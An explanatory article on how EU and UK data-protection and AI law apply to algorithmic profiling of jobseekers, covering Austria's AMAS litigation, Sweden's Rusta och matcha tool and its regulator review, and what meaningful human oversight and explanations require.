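Nothing happens to the shop assistant if she ignores a hotel vacancy on a recommended list, but the same vacancy matters much more if the service formally assigns it to her. In Sweden, jobseekers have to apply for an assigned vacancy, and the service uses these assignments to check that people are available for work, according to *Arbetsförmedlingens arbete med platsanvisningar och platsförslag* (2025), a report by IAF, the country's unemployment insurance inspectorate. The same matching score could pick the vacancy in both cases, so the legal consequences depend on whether the service recommends the vacancy or assigns it.

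A score can also determine what help a person gets. The shop assistant can still find a good vacancy by searching if a recommender leaves it out. But if a profiling tool excludes her from a training programme, she can't get a place by trying harder, and she may never learn that a score counted against her.

### The European rule on automated decisions

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It applies when three conditions hold:

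- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
- It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Such decisions are illegal, even if no one complains, unless the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision, or a law allows it and protects people's rights. Consent is a weak basis for a public employment service, because people who depend on the service for income can hardly refuse freely. The service therefore usually needs a law that allows the decision. Decisions that use health data face tighter limits.

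Taken literally, the word "solely" excludes any tool whose result an adviser has to approve. The EU's Court of Justice closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed it to banks, which made the lending decisions but refused almost every applicant with a poor score. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

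The court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation. The agency could say that it had only done preparatory work and owed them none, while the bank usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes heavy, and employment services have been arguing about the threshold ever since.

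### Austria: an algorithm that won in court too late

Austria's employment service, the AMS, began developing a profiling model called AMAS in 2016 and planned to require its advisers to use it from January 2021. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court, lists the model's ten inputs: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional job market and how long the person had been registered. From these the model calculated the chance that someone would work a certain number of days within a set period, then put the person in a group with high, medium or low chances.

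The developers published one version of the formula in 2018. It adds up weights and converts the total *s* into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Being a woman lowered *s* by 0.14, and being 50 or over lowered it by 0.70. Care duties lowered it by a further 0.15, but only for women. The table applies these weights to five otherwise identical people, starting from a made-up total of 0.80. In the published version, anyone with a more than 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months went into the high group.

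| Jobseeker | Total (*s*) | Predicted chance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0.80 | 69.0% | High |
| Woman under 30 | 0.66 | 65.9% | Medium |
| Woman under 30 with care duties | 0.51 | 62.5% | Medium |
| Man aged 50 or over | 0.10 | 52.5% | Medium |
| Woman aged 50 or over with care duties | −0.19 | 45.3% | Medium |

(The low group depended on a separate formula that looked two years ahead. The table assumes that none of the five fell into it.)

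The weights caused outrage, but a lower score did not always mean less help. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the high group mainly got quick placement, while those in the medium group could get every kind of support, so the young woman in the table would have been better off than the young man. The harm came at the lower boundary, because people in the low group could get 90% to 95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialist training. A 55-year-old who can no longer do her old job probably needs that training most.

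In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the AMS from using the system from January 2021 unless it could find a suitable legal basis. The authority argued that a public body needs a law that explicitly allows profiling, because the score adds new information about a person. It also argued that AMAS made automated decisions, because advisers had the final say only under internal guidelines, which no outsider could enforce, and some advisers might simply adopt the score. The case then went through three rulings.

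1. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. It held that the law on the AMS allowed the processing and that advisers made the decisions.
2. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that ruling aside. It agreed that the AMS could process the data for this purpose, including health data. But the advisers' final say did not settle the matter, since the banks in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. The lower court had to find out how far the score determined a person's group. If it did so to a decisive degree, the AMS would need a law that allowed it, and the judges saw nothing suitable in the act that governs the AMS.
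3. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. It found that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first, and that they could, and sometimes had to, depart from the score.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound reads the ruling as support for continued use of the tool, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all the data after the ban and that the project has definitively ended.

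The 2025 ruling gives other services a list of safeguards that satisfied a court, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The AMS had run AMAS only as a pilot, and the judges relied heavily on its guidelines, training and monitoring. They saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive. Polish job centre staff could also overrule a score but hardly ever did.

### Sweden: who gets into Rusta och matcha

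Sweden's public employment service uses a statistical tool every day to help decide who gets a place in Rusta och matcha ("prepare and match"). Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, describes this as a programme for people who are long-term unemployed or need more support with their job search. Participants choose a provider, which gives them training or guidance.

*Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the letters that jobseekers receive, describes the tool as a neural network that uses 26 variables, including age, gender, education and past unemployment, along with data on the person's postal area, such as income and unemployment levels. The service trained the network on 1.1 million snapshots of jobseekers from a ten-year period. The network estimates the probability of 14 possible situations six months later, and the tool adds the probabilities of two of them,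 having a permanent job and having a temporary or part-time one. Someone likely to get a short contract therefore looks as employable as someone likely to get a permanent post.

The tool combines this probability with the length of the person's current unemployment to produce one of three results: too close to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away. Officials set the thresholds between these results, partly according to available resources, and adjust them from time to time. Two people with identical records could therefore get different results in different years because the budget had changed.

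The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* describes the tool's recommendation as one part of an officer's comprehensive assessment. But the study of the letters found that the service instructed advisers to follow the recommendation in most cases. The study's information from the service goes up to October 2023, so the instructions may have changed. If they haven't, the Swedish tool looks closer to the SCHUFA case than the Austrian tool did, because the Austrian advisers were told to form their own view.

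The privacy regulator, IMY, announced a review of the tool in early November 2026 after tips from the public and media reports. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) lists the review's five questions: whether the tool is lawful, whether it is necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions, and whether jobseekers have been told how it uses their data. Kollega also repeats claims from the newspaper Aftonbladet that the tool is inaccurate, that advisers don't know how it works, and that lawyers at the service resigned in protest.

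IMY planned to send six people to the service for a full day on 24 November. Wallenrud (2026) reports in *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* that the service would have to demonstrate the system live, with technicians, lawyers and managers there to answer questions. IMY would then interview advisers online over the following weeks. The interviews matter most for Article 22 because they can show how often advisers depart from the recommendation and what happens when they do. No findings had appeared by early December.

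If IMY concludes that the tool makes automated decisions, the service will need a law that allows them. Swedish administrative law already lets public authorities decide cases automatically, but it is doubtful whether such a general permission contains the safeguards the GDPR requires. A government inquiry has proposed new legislation on the service's work. IMY complained in its *Yttrande över Ny reglering för den arbetsmarknadspolitiska verksamheten* that the draft doesn't define the activities it covers, so neither the service nor jobseekers could tell what data processing it allowed.

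IMY's reviews can affect which systems agencies use. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that, after IMY intervened, Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model that flagged people for benefit fraud investigations.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems and puts the strictest duties short of a ban on those it classes as high-risk. One of the two relevant high-risk categories covers recruitment and selection, including placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The other covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them.

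The table gives the likely position of the main kinds of tool. No court has ruled on most of these cases.

| Tool | Automated decision under the GDPR? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| List of vacancies or occupations that a jobseeker can ignore | Almost certainly not | Unclear for vacancies, because of "targeted job adverts"; probably not for occupations |
| AI career assistant, such as Austria's Berufsinfomat | No, if it only gives advice | Probably not |
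| List of candidates for an adviser or employer | Possibly, if people left off it have almost no chance of the job | Yes |
| Profiling that affects entry to a programme | Yes, if advisers rely on it heavily | Probably |
| Software that flags people for benefit sanctions | Yes, if the flag largely settles the outcome | Probably |

The Act exempts some systems in these categories that pose little risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Predicting someone's chances of work is profiling, so a service can't use the exemption for a score that does this, even if an adviser reviews it.

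The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so it may not cover older tools such as a simple score with weights chosen by experts, like the French one described earlier. A service could then replace a learned model with a cruder formula and face fewer duties, even though the effect on jobseekers might be the same. The GDPR would still apply, whether the score comes from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

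A service that uses a high-risk system must have it overseen by trained people with the authority to overrule it, and must tell jobseekers that it is using such a system to make or support decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The original Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use, unless the design changed significantly. The Swedish tool could therefore run for years before the AI Act affects it, so the GDPR matters more for now. The lighter duty for chatbots, to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, was not delayed.

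Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most of these decisions as long as the organisation informs the person and lets them give their side, ask for a human to step in and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health. The British test is whether a human had "meaningful involvement", so a jobcentre that used a score to choose who gets a course would face much the same question as the AMS. That question doesn't arise for Work Hub's assistant as long as it only gives advice.

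### What oversight takes

The Austrian and Swedish tools both leave the decision formally to an adviser, but they give the adviser very different means of making it.

| | Austria (as the court described it in 2025) | Sweden (as the study of letters described it) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An explanation of each result, and a person in every regional office who could check doubtful ones | A recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors |
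| Authority | Advisers could correct the result, and the software could not change it back | Instructions to follow the recommendation in most cases |
| The jobseeker's view | Advisers had to record any disagreement | A meeting with the jobseeker, then a letter from a template |
| Complaints | An ombudsperson in each office | Written reasons for a refusal only on request |

An adviser's authority means little without time to use it. AMAS took no account of motivation, addiction, debts or housing, and it recorded education in only three levels, so advisers had to ask about the rest. In a ten-minute appointment, two minutes reading the result and one minute on each of those four topics would leave four minutes for everything else. The Austrian authority similarly argued that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The first court dismissed this as a question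 of how the AMS supervised its staff. That seems wrong in practice, since the AMS chooses how long appointments last.

A signature shows only that an adviser's name is on the case. In Sweden an adviser signs the letter, but the software writes the reasons, and the service told advisers not to change them. A jobseeker would naturally assume that the adviser wrote them.

The share of results that advisers approve doesn't show how much they rely on the tool either. Suppose they approve the suggested group for 95 of every 100 clients. If they would have chosen the same group for 90 of them without seeing the score, the score changed about five decisions. If they would have chosen it for only 60, the score changed about 35, and the service has a much bigger legal problem. A service could measure this by hiding the score in a random sample of cases until the adviser has recorded a judgement. The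 AMS monitored how often advisers corrected the score. This can reveal offices where nobody does, but it can't distinguish between these two situations.

### Explanations and appeals

A jobseeker can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The Swedish letters of acceptance name the factors that counted most, such as unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time, but don't show whether each one raised or lowered the person's chances. Advisers also struggle to understand the reasons, and some call the system a black box. The order of the factors isn't a fully reliable guide to their weight, because the template always puts unemployment duration first. People who are refused a place have the most reason to appeal, but they get a written statement only if they ask for one.

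European law now requires more than this when a decision counts as automated. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people have the right to learn how such a decision about them was made (BvD-News, 2025). The case concerned a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company had to explain in understandable terms which data it had used and how. It didn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula would not have been enough. The court suggested that one way to explain a decision is to show how different data would have changed the result.

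For a Swedish jobseeker, such an explanation might be (with invented numbers): "You have been unemployed for four months. With the same record and eight months of unemployment, you would have been offered a place." She could check the four months against her own records, and she would know when to ask again. If the service had recently moved the threshold, the letter should mention that too, because the reason for the refusal would then have nothing to do with her.

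An appeal also needs a reviewer who can change the outcome. If the reviewer sees the same score and has the same instruction to follow it, the decision will almost always be the same. Reviewers should be able to correct the record, consider facts the model left out, and grant the place. If the data contain an error, such as a wrong occupation code, the GDPR gives people a separate right to have it corrected, even if the tool makes no automated decisions.

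The service is responsible for all this and must be able to prove that it followed the rules. It can't pass that duty to the adviser who signed or to the firm that supplied the software. A supplier that calculates the scores itself may also be responsible for them, as SCHUFA was, so a jobseeker may have claims against both the service and the supplier.
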